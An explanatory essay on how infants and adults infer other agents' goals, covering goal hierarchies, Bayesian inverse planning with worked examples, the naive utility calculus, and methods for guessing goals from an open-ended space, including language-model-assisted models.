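An observer may know what an agent is trying to do without knowing why. Suppose a woman reaches for a coffee pot to get coffee, and she wants coffee so that she will feel awake. Psychologists call this a goal hierarchy, in which each goal is a means to the one above it.

The levels are useful for different predictions. An observer who knows that she is reaching for the pot can predict where her hand will be in a second. If he knows that she wants coffee, he can also predict what she may do if the pot is empty. If he knows that she wants to feel awake, he can guess that she might take a cold shower if there is no coffee in the house, but knowing only this goal would give him little reason to watch the pot.

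A higher goal differs from a coarse one. "She wants something from the kitchen" leaves out details of what she wants, whereas "she wants to feel awake" gives her reason for getting coffee. An observer can know exactly which coffee she wants without knowing why she wants it.

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe how adults use the levels together. Someone who thinks a friend is making coffee expects her to fetch water, heat it, and put coffee into a cup or machine. If she reaches for the tea bags instead, he can decide that she is making tea. If he also thinks the drink is for him, he can tell her that he doesn't like tea. He was wrong about which drink she was making, but he can still use what he knows about why she is making it.

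Infants understand the lowest level of goals first, following the goals of simple actions such as reaching by five or six months (*Infant action understanding*, 2024). An action is harder to understand when its goal is something other than the object in the person's hand, as when someone slices an apple with a knife. Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015) say in *Shifting goals* that when infants learn to carry out multi-step actions, their focus shifts from the means to the more distant goal.

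Some evidence suggests that infants can understand two levels by their first birthday. In a 2000 experiment by Woodward and Sommerville that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the original box than when it touched the box that now held the original toy. They seem to have understood that the hand was touching the box to get the toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes, so that opening a box was pointless, infants showed no such expectation. Csibra also cites a 2001 study in which 10-month-olds understood moving an obstacle as a step towards reaching an object behind it, but only if the obstacle was in the way.

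By 14 months, infants also use this distinction to decide what to copy. In an experiment Csibra reviews, they watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a minority did. The others apparently took the forehead to be a means she had used because her hands were busy.

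This evidence only concerns goals a step or two up the hierarchy. The light and the toy are visible results, and the experimenters could test infants' expectations by moving or hiding things. Feeling awake has no such result, so the experiments don't show that infants attribute a purpose of this kind. Infants can predict which box the hand will touch without knowing why anyone would want the toy.

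### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, offer one possible explanation for why infants would copy a woman who used her forehead when her hands were free. They argue that when an action is clearly intentional but doesn't serve any outside end, people conclude that the movement itself is the goal, as in dancing. They suggest that children may copy apparently pointless steps for the same reason.

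Schachner and Carey showed 128 American adults an animated character called Tim, who repeatedly jumped, slid to one side and came back, alternating sides. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 said that he meant to do this. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty of them said that Tim meant to make the movements, for example "to jump, and then slide". Thirty-three gave him a goal beyond the movements themselves, such as reaching something high up, and others said he was dancing, exercising or entertaining himself. Only two said he had no intention.

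The viewers then watched Tim make one more move and said whether they had expected it. Among those who had named only the movement as his goal, 84% gave answers that fitted the left-right pattern continuing. Among those who had given Tim only an outside goal in the empty scene, 58% did, which is no better than chance. Someone who thinks Tim is looking for something invisible has no way of knowing where he will look next. When the balls were visible, 92% of answers fitted Tim sorting the next ball correctly, even though this broke the pattern. Having a goal in mind was therefore not enough for a prediction, because viewers also needed to know how the goal related to something in the scene or to the movement itself.

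A second experiment with 62 adults confirmed that the movement had to look deliberate for viewers to see it as Tim's goal. Tim followed the same path, but for 30 viewers he was asleep while a machine pushed him around. None of them said that the movement was his goal, compared with about 47% of the viewers who saw Tim move by himself.

Schachner and Carey argue that viewers conclude an agent's goal is the movement itself only when other explanations fail, because this explanation can fit any movement. It becomes useful only when the viewer notices a pattern and assumes it will continue.

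It isn't clear whether infants reason like this. Those who expected the rectangle to keep squeezing through narrow gaps may have thought that squeezing was its goal, but the experiment didn't rule out another explanation.

### Helping someone get what she wants

A helper's goal depends on somebody else's. If a man wants to help his friend, he will fetch her tea or a biscuit, depending on which she wants. An observer can know that he wants to help before knowing what she wants. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, call the helper's goal a second-order goal. On their account, a helper tries to raise another agent's utility, either by getting her something better or by reducing the effort she needs to get what she already wants.

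The first three experiments tested 12-month-olds, 24 in each. A yellow circle took a long way round a wall to reach a strawberry, unless a green square opened a shorter route for it. In the first test, the square could open either of two doors with the same effort, but one gave the circle a shorter route. In the second test, the square moved either an obstacle that was in the circle's way or one that wasn't. If infants understood the square as trying to save the circle effort, they should have looked longer when the square did the less helpful thing.

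The infants showed no clear difference in looking time in the first two tests. A Bayes factor above 1 favours a difference, and one below 1 favours no difference. It was 0.54 in the first test, which is inconclusive, and 0.11 in the second, which is fairly good evidence that there was no difference. In the third experiment, the circle itself took a needless detour, and infants looked much longer at that (17.3 seconds against 10.0, with a Bayes factor of 324). So the infants could understand what the circle was trying to do but showed no sign of understanding that the square was trying to make it easier.

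The researchers then tested 64 three-year-olds over video calls. The children met a green character who liked apples and could be stopped by rocks. When asked to help it by moving one of two rocks, they did not reliably choose the one that opened the shorter path. They chose it 59% of the time when there was one apple and 45% when there was an apple behind each rock. The children may still have understood helping, because moving either rock let the character reach an apple.

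The children then watched two other characters move rocks and said which had helped. When one character shortened the green character's route and the other moved an irrelevant rock, children chose the first 61% of the time. This rose to 64% when the other character had blocked the short route. Both results are better than chance, but the 61% only just. About half the children in that case initially answered "both".

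Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues conclude that children understand helping as raising another agent's utility at least by preschool age. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that children understand helping as getting the other agent whatever it wants. The green character always wanted an apple, so a child could have answered correctly by thinking that helpers clear the way to apples. A stronger test would vary what the green character wanted and measure whether children expected the helper to act differently.

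### Unknown, coarse or open-ended?

These experiments are most relevant to cases where the observer doesn't know the agent's goal or represents it only coarsely. By about their first birthday, infants seem able to infer an agent's goal before seeing the agent reach it. At 9 months, they can expect an agent to return to an object without having seen how the agent ranks the alternatives. Neither ability requires a finite specification of what the agent wants.

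The experiments can't distinguish these two kinds of ignorance. An infant watching the chase might think only that the large ball wants to get to the small one. Or she might be unsure whether it wants to catch the small ball, touch it or stay beside it. In either case, she would expect the balls to end up together and look longer if they didn't.

The adults who watched Tim in an empty space came up with many goals that nobody had suggested to them, which is some evidence that people can work with an open-ended set of possible goals. The infant experiments don't provide this evidence because they compare two outcomes.

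None of the studies shows that infants can represent an unsettled end. The balls and blocks never behave as if they were still working out a goal. Hernik and Southgate mention a 2011 study in which an actor began reaching for one object, changed his mind and reached for another, but he may have had a definite goal at each moment. An inexhaustible end would continue after any single success, and the closest case is Wagner and Carey's ball that followed without catching up. Infants had no clear expectation about how that would end, but the result would be the same if they had seen no purpose in the ball's movement.

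## Working backwards from actions to goals

Looking times can show that an infant found one ending stranger than another, but not how sure she was about what would happen. Adults can say how sure they are, and cognitive scientists have used their answers to test inverse planning, a mathematical model of goal inference. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it efficiently. In inverse planning, an observer works backwards from the observed actions to the goals that would have made them a sensible plan.

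### Bayes' rule for goals

When a friend walks over to the kettle, she might be going to descale it. That would explain her walk perfectly, but people seldom get up from the couch to descale a kettle, so her host should still bet on tea. He has to consider both how well each goal explains the action and how likely the goal was in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines the two by multiplying them:

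P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

Here g is a goal and a is an action. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would take this action. P(g | a) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every goal on his list, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

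The host can get the priors from the time of day and what he knows about his friend. To get the likelihoods, he needs a theory of how people with goals behave. Inverse planning uses the efficiency principle, loosened to allow for mistakes:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) defines the cost as that of the lowest-cost complete plan for reaching g that begins with a. The exponential function, exp, turns each cost into a positive number that shrinks as the cost grows, so a high-cost action is unlikely but never impossible.

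The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent takes the lowest-cost option. If β is 0, she is equally likely to choose any option, so the observer learns nothing from watching her. If β is very large, she almost always takes the lowest-cost option, so a single step that would be wasteful for a given goal nearly rules that goal out. When β is 1, an action that costs one unit more than another is about 2.7 times less likely. β can be interpreted only if the units of cost are known, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

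### The friend in the kitchen

Suppose the host thinks his friend has got up to make tea, get a snack or wash up. She can head for either the kettle or the fridge. The sink is near the kettle, so heading for the kettle takes slightly less effort if she wants to wash up. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and she heads for the kettle.

| Goal | Prior | Cost if she heads for the kettle | Cost if she heads for the fridge | Likelihood of heading for the kettle | Posterior |
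|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Snack | 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Washing up | 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

For tea, the likelihood is exp(−4) divided by the sum of exp(−4) and exp(−6), which is about 0.88. Multiplying by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.44. The same steps give 0.036 for the snack and 0.146 for washing up. The three products add up to 0.622, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors.

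Heading for the kettle makes the snack much less likely but does little to distinguish tea from washing up, which also becomes slightly more probable. Assuming a more efficient friend (β = 3) lowers the probability of the snack to about 0.001 but raises tea only to 0.72, because a very efficient person would go to the kettle side of the kitchen for either tea or washing up. If she had headed for the fridge instead, with β at 1, the probability of the snack would have risen to 0.70.

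The host needs very little information about what his friend wants. For each goal, only the difference between the costs of the two routes matters, so adding 10 to both costs for tea would leave every posterior unchanged. He doesn't have to know how badly she wants tea or which kind she would choose, as long as every kind starts at the kettle. He does need a list of goals and a rough idea of each route's cost for each one.

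### Mice and aliens in mazes

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) tested whether people's expectations change as Bayes' rule predicts. Sixteen adults watched animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall, and were told that the mouse had learned to take a fairly direct path. Each adult saw two series of four runs. In one, the mouse always ran more or less straight to the cheese. In the other, it always ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box first. After each run, the adults rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place.

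The first run was the same in both series, and people favoured the direct path equally after it. In the series with detours, they became more confident in the indirect path after every further run. The direct runs also passed through the unmarked spot, so "get the cheese by way of that spot" fitted everything people saw in either series. The model explains the difference by giving simple goals a higher prior. When both goals fit the runs, the simple one is more probable. When the mouse keeps making detours, the simple goal requires a series of unlikely mistakes, and the product of their probabilities eventually becomes too small for the higher prior to offset.

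Baker and colleagues also ran their model on a version of the jumping-circle experiment, and its predictions showed the same pattern as the infants' looking times. Gergely thought that infants in the control group, who saw the circle jump over nothing, had found no goal, but in the model the circle has a more complicated goal, to reach the other circle by way of a point in the air.

In the main study, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of an "alien" moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal.

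As in the teleological stance, the model predicts actions from the goal and the surroundings alone, and it assumes that the alien can see the whole maze. Each move carries a penalty equal to its length, standing still carries the same penalty as a step, and the penalties end when the alien reaches the goal.

The researchers compared three versions of the model, which allow different kinds of goals. Their example is a woman who is walking down the street, stops, and runs back the other way. If she can have only one fixed goal, her turn has to be a mistake. If her goal can change, she may have changed her mind. If she can have a subgoal on the way to her final goal, she may have been posting a letter. The researchers also tested the rule of thumb that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards.

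The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| What people judged | People | One fixed goal | Changing goals | Possible subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the alien is going now | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Where it was going earlier on its path | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
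| Which path it will take from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning, because in most of the 99 animations the last move pointed to the same goal as the whole path. In some of the exceptions, the alien went around the wall even though a gap offered a shorter way to B. A few steps later, its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb can't explain these ratings, because it ignores the earlier path and the route the alien didn't take.

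If the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B. The version with one fixed goal still favoured A, because all the earlier evidence counted against B. The version with changing goals matched people's judgements best when it treated goal changes as possible but uncommon.

The third experiment tested prediction. People watched up to four complete paths and then rated which of two paths the same alien would take from a different starting point. The fixed-goal version always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal version treated every detour as a change of goal and predicted more of them, so it couldn't predict a regular stop. Only the subgoal version matched people's growing confidence that an alien which kept passing through the same square would do so again. Similarly, if a man passes the market on his way home from both work and the doctor's, a neighbour would expect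 him to pass it again on his way home from somewhere else.

Subgoals raise a problem that also arose in the infant experiments. An observer who can always assume an unnoticed reason can explain almost anything. Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and that a goal with enough subgoals can fit any path exactly. A Bayesian observer limits this problem by giving complicated goals lower prior probabilities. One small swerve is then not enough evidence for a subgoal, but the same large detour from several starting points may be.

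The theory is less settled than the impressive correlations make it look. No single version fitted all three experiments, and the best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5 among the best-fitting versions. The researchers did check the fits on judgements they had not used to choose these values. They also found that, in each experiment, the version that best matched people's judgements also best explained how the aliens moved, so people may have been working out what kind of goal the aliens had. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three experiments. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) is stricter about β, fixing it at 0.5 in advance for all four of its experiments.

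The correlations also use average ratings. If people on average rate goal A twice as likely as goal B, each person may be unsure, or people may be confident but disagree with one another. A close fit to the average therefore can't show that individuals keep several weighted goals in mind.

### Separating what something costs from what it is worth

In the kitchen example, the host could work out what his friend was probably doing without knowing how much she wanted it. But he would need to know that to predict whether she would still make tea if the kitchen were three floors down. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people answer such questions by estimating rewards and costs separately. Utility is then the reward of an outcome minus the cost of the actions that lead to it:

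U = R − C

On this account, people expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if no plan is worth carrying out. Doing nothing is therefore informative too. A friend who stays on the couch may want tea, but not enough to get up for it.

The theory is "naïve" in the sense that it describes what ordinary people assume about one another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues don't claim that people really maximise utility, and point out that utility theory often fails to predict economic behaviour. They compare the naïve utility calculus to everyday ideas about physics, which are too simple but work well enough for most purposes.

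A single choice reveals very little about reward and effort separately. If Sally climbs over a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies, or she may find walls easy to climb. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014) tested whether children can separate the two by comparing choices. They introduced five- and six-year-olds to a puppet called Ernie, who climbed a short box easily but was slow and out of breath climbing a tall one. Ernie took a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on the short box. He took the watermelon when it was on the short box and the banana was on the tall one. They then asked the children which treat Ernie liked most. They varied the order of the choices and which treat he preferred.

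Ernie chose each treat once, so a child who only counted his choices would have no reason to pick either one as his favorite. But suppose the banana is worth 5 to him and the watermelon 4, and climbing the short box takes 1 unit of effort and the tall box 3. When both treats are on the short box, subtracting the effort leaves 4 for the banana and 3 for the watermelon, so he takes the banana. Moving the banana to the tall box lowers its total to 2, so he takes the watermelon even though he likes bananas more.

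Twelve of the 16 children named the treat Ernie had chosen when both were equally easy to reach. In a control group, the treats were on the table beside the boxes, so moving one didn't make it harder to get. Only seven of those 16 children gave the corresponding answer. These results fit the theory, but they are modest evidence for it. Twelve out of 16 is significantly better than chance only on a one-tailed test, and the difference between the two groups is not significant on a standard exact test (p is about 0.15).

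The other experiments strengthen the case. In one, children knew that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, while Grover liked both equally. Both puppets took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. The children had to say which puppet couldn't climb, and 12 of 16 chose Cookie Monster, who had given up the treat he preferred. With the roles reversed and different treats, 13 of 16 chose Grover. The journal version, *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2015), reports four experiments with 96 children in total.

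Infants may make a simpler inference of the same kind. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but made more effort for one of them. The infants then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. This held whether the researchers varied the height, width or steepness of the obstacle. The infants had no other evidence of the agent's preferences, so they seem to have inferred them from its effort.

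To answer correctly about Ernie, a child only needs to know that Ernie prefers one treat and that the tall box is enough trouble to change his choice. The formula contains exact numbers, but the children could answer using a rough ranking.

### What if people are often inefficient?

People pace while they talk on the phone, take the long way round because they are daydreaming, and walk differently when they are sad. If observers expected everyone to take the most efficient route, they would keep seeing purposes in movements that have none. A low β helps a little because it allows for mistakes. But the rule treats them as random, whereas someone who always wanders along the window before sitting down is inefficient in a predictable way. Lowering β enough to cover her habit would also make her purposeful movements less informative about her goals.

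In *Beyond rationality* (2020), Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger suggest that observers compare an agent's movements with how that agent usually moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's quirks and discounted them when working out its goal. In the second, people explained in their own words why an agent had moved as it did. Whether they gave a purpose for an unnecessary movement depended on how efficient it was for that agent, rather than on how efficient the path was objectively.

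Whether a detour is evidence of a purpose depends on how the person usually walks. If a friend who normally walks straight across the room to the kitchen goes along the window instead, her host may think she is looking for something outside. He can ignore the same detour from a friend who always wanders along the window.

This answers the objection well when the observer has seen the agent before, but less well with strangers, because he has only a general idea of how people move. He can also learn the wrong baseline. If the friend walks along the window every evening to check on her bicycle, an observer who has learned to discount the detour will miss her reason for it.

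Other failures arise from agents' mistakes rather than their style of movement. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) argues that models of mostly efficient agents can't explain why people lock themselves out of their houses or lose at chess. It extends inverse planning to agents who may have mistaken goals, make bad plans or carry out good plans badly. An observer who allows for such mistakes can recognise from a failed attempt what someone was trying to do, but has more explanations to choose between.

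### Choosing from a list

In the first two maze experiments, Baker and colleagues marked every possible final goal with a letter and asked people to divide their confidence among three of them. In the third, the model allowed a goal or subgoal in any square of the grid. The list of goals was still finite, and each goal was definite because the alien either reaches a square or doesn't. The children who watched Ernie had two treats to choose from. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), such restricted lists are typical of Bayesian inverse planning.

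The experiments therefore show that people can weigh definite goals sensibly when given a list, but they can't show whether people think this way without one. The model can represent a coarse goal by grouping definite ones. In the kitchen example, "she wants something to eat or drink" has a posterior probability of about 0.77, the sum of the probabilities for tea and a snack. But a host who has only the coarse goal in mind could give the same answer.

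A goal that is missing from the list gets no probability, however well it fits. Suppose the friend walks to the kettle to get the phone she left charging beside it. The calculation still gives tea a probability of 0.71, because the posteriors for tea, a snack and washing up have to add up to 1. Bayes' rule can't add this goal to the list, so the host has to think of it himself.

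## How people guess a goal when the possibilities are unlimited

A host who worries about missing his friend's goal could start with a longer list. Besides tea, a snack and washing up, he could include fetching a phone, checking the oven, feeding the cat and several hundred other goals, and then apply Bayes' rule to all of them. But he would have to work out a plan for every goal and update it whenever his friend did something new. If he considers G goals over T actions, and puts up to B units of effort into each goal after each action, the total work can reach G × B × T units, which grows in proportion to the length of the list.

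Lists of goals also get long quickly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that 9 to 11 lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. Yet someone who watches a friend for a few moments can usually think of a plausible goal or two, apparently without considering hundreds of others first.

### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people find likely goals by mentally completing what the agent has started. People know which things usually go together, so when a friend boils a kettle, tea comes to mind. This recall takes about as long no matter how many other goals she might have. The guess may be wrong, so the observer then uses inverse planning to check whether someone who wanted tea would have acted as she did.

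Their algorithm goes through four steps after every action:

1. Propose a few goals. The observer looks at what the agent has just achieved and thinks of goals it could be part of.
2. Simulate a plan for each goal, to see roughly how someone who had it from the start would have acted.
3. Weight each goal by how well its plan fits the actions and how common the goal is. The weight also corrects for how easily the goal came to mind, so that a goal doesn't become more probable merely because the observer often thinks of it.
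4. Resample. The observer draws a fixed number of goals at random from the new guesses and the ones kept from before, with better odds for those with higher weights, and forgets the rest.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure a particle filter. In the researchers' example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom. The agent puts the *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the observer thinks of "pink". Then the agent puts a *t* on top of the *p*. "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but an agent trying to spell it would have moved the *p* to the tower instead of covering it with another block.

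To see how the check works with numbers, suppose the *t* was on top of a *w*, so that moving it also frees the *w* for "wink". The observer starts out favouring "pink", and the agent has three possible moves. For each one, the table gives the total number of moves needed to finish each word, counting that move. It uses the action rule from the kitchen example with β = 1.

| Word | Probability before | Moves if *p* goes on the tower | Moves if *t* goes on *p* | Moves if *t* goes on the table | Likelihood of putting *t* on *p* | Probability after |
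|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Wink | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

One move is enough to make "wink" the most likely guess. If the observer keeps only two guesses and draws them independently, the chance of drawing "wink" twice and losing "pink" is about one in three (0.57 × 0.57). Two people who reason the same way and see the same moves can therefore end up with different guesses.

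The algorithm takes much less planning than comparing every word. With 800 words, ten actions and up to 100 units of planning to check one word against one action, comparing every word takes up to 800,000 units. An observer who thinks of two new words after each action and keeps two needs fewer than 13,000, even if she checks each new word against everything the agent has done so far.

### The Block Words experiment

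Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 American adults fluent in English. Each watched 8 of 16 animated scenes in which an agent stacked blocks. Earlier versions of the task had given people 5 to 20 words to choose from, but these participants knew only that the agent was spelling an English word of three to eight letters. The animation paused several times so they could type as many guesses as they liked and delete guesses they no longer believed.

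The researchers designed four kinds of scenes. In some, the agent stacked the word more or less in order, so people could guess it by completing the latest tower. Others resembled the "pink" example. In one of these, the agent put the *m* on the *f*, which made "take" more likely than "make" or "fake". In "garden path" scenes, the first moves suggested a word, but the agent was only moving blocks that were in the way. In the remaining scenes, the agent spelled longer or less common words, such as "wizard" and "aft".

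The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three methods. The first was the full algorithm. The second used exact inference, weighing every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scene). The third completed partial words without checking whether the agent's actions made sense.

They measured the overlap between two sets of guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. For each word, they took the smaller of the two probabilities and added these up, then divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one observer is certain of "take" and another is evenly split between "take" and "make", their overlap is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or 0.33.

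The full algorithm came closest to people, but the gaps between the methods were small. Its overlap with people was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses it kept, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing alone. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared the halves, the overlap was 0.44.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the overall scores. The researchers chose the algorithm's settings to maximise its overlap with these same people. Its advantage also depends on a good method of generating words. When it kept two guesses and completed a randomly chosen tower instead of focusing on the agent's latest move, its overlap fell to 0.29, below that of exact inference.

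The researchers also excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses. In 36 of these, people never updated their guesses, and in 139 they added guesses but never removed any. Both patterns went against the instructions, so excluding them was reasonable. But the exclusions probably make people look better at discarding bad guesses than they were.

The differences between scenes are better evidence. In scenes like the "pink" example, people were considerably more accurate than the method that only completed words, so they must have used the agent's other moves too. But garden-path scenes also misled them. In one, they still favoured "atom" and "custom" after eight actions, a mistake exact inference would have avoided. An observer who first guesses from the latest letters, and then checks only a few guesses, would show both patterns.

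The algorithm matched people best when it kept only two guesses. This is weak evidence that people consider two goals at once, because its overlap with people's guesses was 0.35 with two guesses and 0.34 with five, ten, twenty or fifty. People's responses also varied most like those of the two-guess version, but the payment rule may have affected how many guesses they typed. A correct word earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses listed. Adding a less likely word lowered a person's expected payment, so people had a reason to leave out words they were still considering.

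People also had to type complete words. A participant may have been thinking only of "something ending in -ake" and chosen "take" or "make" when the animation paused. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people reason with a few definite goals or with a coarse goal that they fill in when asked.

### Unlimited goals from a limited set of parts

Participants in Block Words could draw on the English words they knew, but nobody has learned a list of everything a person might want. One solution is to build goals out of parts. If the friend can want tea and can want a biscuit, she can also want both, either one, or tea and then a biscuit. Psychologists call such desires compositional. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues applied the idea to goal inference in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (2017).

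People can combine a few parts into a very large number of goals. With ten simple conditions and the word "then", someone can describe 1,000 three-step goals and a million six-step goals, if steps can repeat. With no limit on length, the number of goals is infinite, although each description is finite.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, tested how well this describes goals that people make up. They showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game that could be scored. They collected 98 games and translated each one by hand into a computer program. In one game, for example, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. The program checks that the player holds the ball, then that the ball flies and touches the wall, then that the player holds or touches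 it again. It gives a score to anything the player might do in the room.

The games reused many of the same parts. When the researchers ignored which objects a game used, they found 126 structures. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They usually threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls. An observer who knows this can rule out many goals when she sees someone pick up a ball.

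But combining parts doesn't always produce something a person would want. Davidson and colleagues built a program that generated new games and asked 100 people to rate some of them alongside games that participants had invented. When a generated game was of the same general type as a human one, the ratings did not differ significantly. Raters found generated games less human-like, less fun and harder to understand, however, when they were of a type that no participant had invented. In one of these games, the player threw golf balls into a bin and stacked blocks, then lost four points for every ball that landed in the bin. The rules are exact, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing them. An observer who builds goals out of parts therefore also needs some idea of which combinations people find worth pursuing.

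*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses goal programs to infer people's goals from their behaviour. People invented 394 goals for a game in which they launched a ball past bins, conveyor belts and portals. They set their own scoring rules, then recorded at least six attempts. One person gave 5 points for landing the ball in a bin and 8 for touching every conveyor belt.

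The researchers calculated the score of every combination of power and angle under each goal. They assumed people were more likely to choose shots that scored well or were close to shots that did. Given a person's attempts and two to eight possible goals, their method picked the right goal more often than chance, without prior information about which goals people prefer. But the researchers didn't ask people to make the same guesses, and they supplied the list of goals. They leave open-ended inference, in which the method would have to construct the goals itself, for future work.

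### Building a model for the occasion

The list of possible goals depends on the situation, and often on something the observer has just heard. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend bumbling around a dark kitchen. An observer who has heard that this friend gets hungry around midnight and keeps chocolate on the highest pantry shelf can guess from a few glimpses that he is after the chocolate.

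Their system uses a language model to turn a written description and pictures into a small model of the situation, including what the agent can do, what it can see, and which goals it might have. A separate program then does the inverse planning.

They tested the system on three kinds of puzzles: a student choosing between food trucks, an astronaut crossing different types of terrain to collect packages, and players collecting keys to reach gems behind locked doors. The table shows how closely the system's answers correlated with people's average judgements. It also shows the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, answering the questions directly.

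| What people judged | Ying and colleagues' system | o3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the student believed about the food trucks | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Which food the student wanted | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How much the astronaut valued each package | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| How hard each terrain was to cross | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Which gem the player wanted, in five versions | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.52 to 0.81 |

In the gem puzzles, the system agreed with people about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. In one example, the written rules change the guesses even though the player's movements are identical. The player passes up the nearer blue keys for one farther away. If each key opens only one door, people and the system both rate gem B as the probable goal. If the instructions allow keys to be reused, they rate gem A about equally likely, because the same key then opens both doors on the way to it.

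Inverse planning was important. When the researchers instead gave the language model the finished description of the situation and asked it to judge directly, its correlations on the first four questions fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. But this was a small model, and o3 did as well as the full system on some of the puzzles. The comparison also includes no model newer than 2025, so it provides little evidence about what current language models can do alone.

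The puzzles don't test whether the system can generate an unexpected goal, because its instructions mentioned the gems and people rated the same four options. Ying and colleagues also note that their system needs explicit rules that a human observer would take for granted, such as that people can't walk through buildings.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested how people deal with information nobody had planned for, in experiments about sports rather than goals. People read about a series of tug-of-war matches, canoe races or biathlons, then judged how strong each athlete was, how much effort or accuracy they had shown, and who would win next.

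Wong and colleagues' system first uses a language model to retrieve background knowledge that might be relevant, such as the fact that stronger athletes tend to row faster. It then writes a small program that describes how factors like strength and speed affect one another, and runs the program to calculate the answers. The researchers suggest that people do something similar because considering everything they know would take far too much work.

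In the last experiment, other participants had added details that a program written in advance wouldn't have included, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink or had pulled a shoulder muscle. The system matched the judgements of 20 new participants better than the same language model did alone, and its advantage was largest in this experiment. But it was better at recombining familiar ideas than at inventing new ones. It couldn't properly handle comments like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

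The same method could help a host whose list of his friend's possible goals doesn't include getting a phone. If he remembers that his friend left one charging beside the kettle, he can add "get the phone" and redo the calculation. His list is short at any moment, but there is no fixed limit on what he could add.

### Can every goal on an endless list be exact?

People can think of endlessly many goals, but each goal could still have a finite specification. For example, there are infinitely many possible programs for scoring a game, and each one is finite. An observer can therefore consider an unlimited range of goals while treating each one as definite.

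The models in this section treat each possible goal as definite and the observer as unsure which one the agent has. In Block Words, the observer is unsure whether the agent is spelling "take" or some other word. In the launching game, each goal is a program that scores every shot. The success of these models is evidence that an observer can consider an unlimited number of possible goals without assuming that any of them is open-ended.

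But these goals are exact only within a very small world, whereas a finite specification has to cover every possible situation. The program for throwing a ball at a wall scores anything that could happen in the simulated bedroom. It doesn't determine whether the player would carry on after breaking a neighbour's window, or how many points she would give up to answer the door. An observer can predict her next throw without knowing either.

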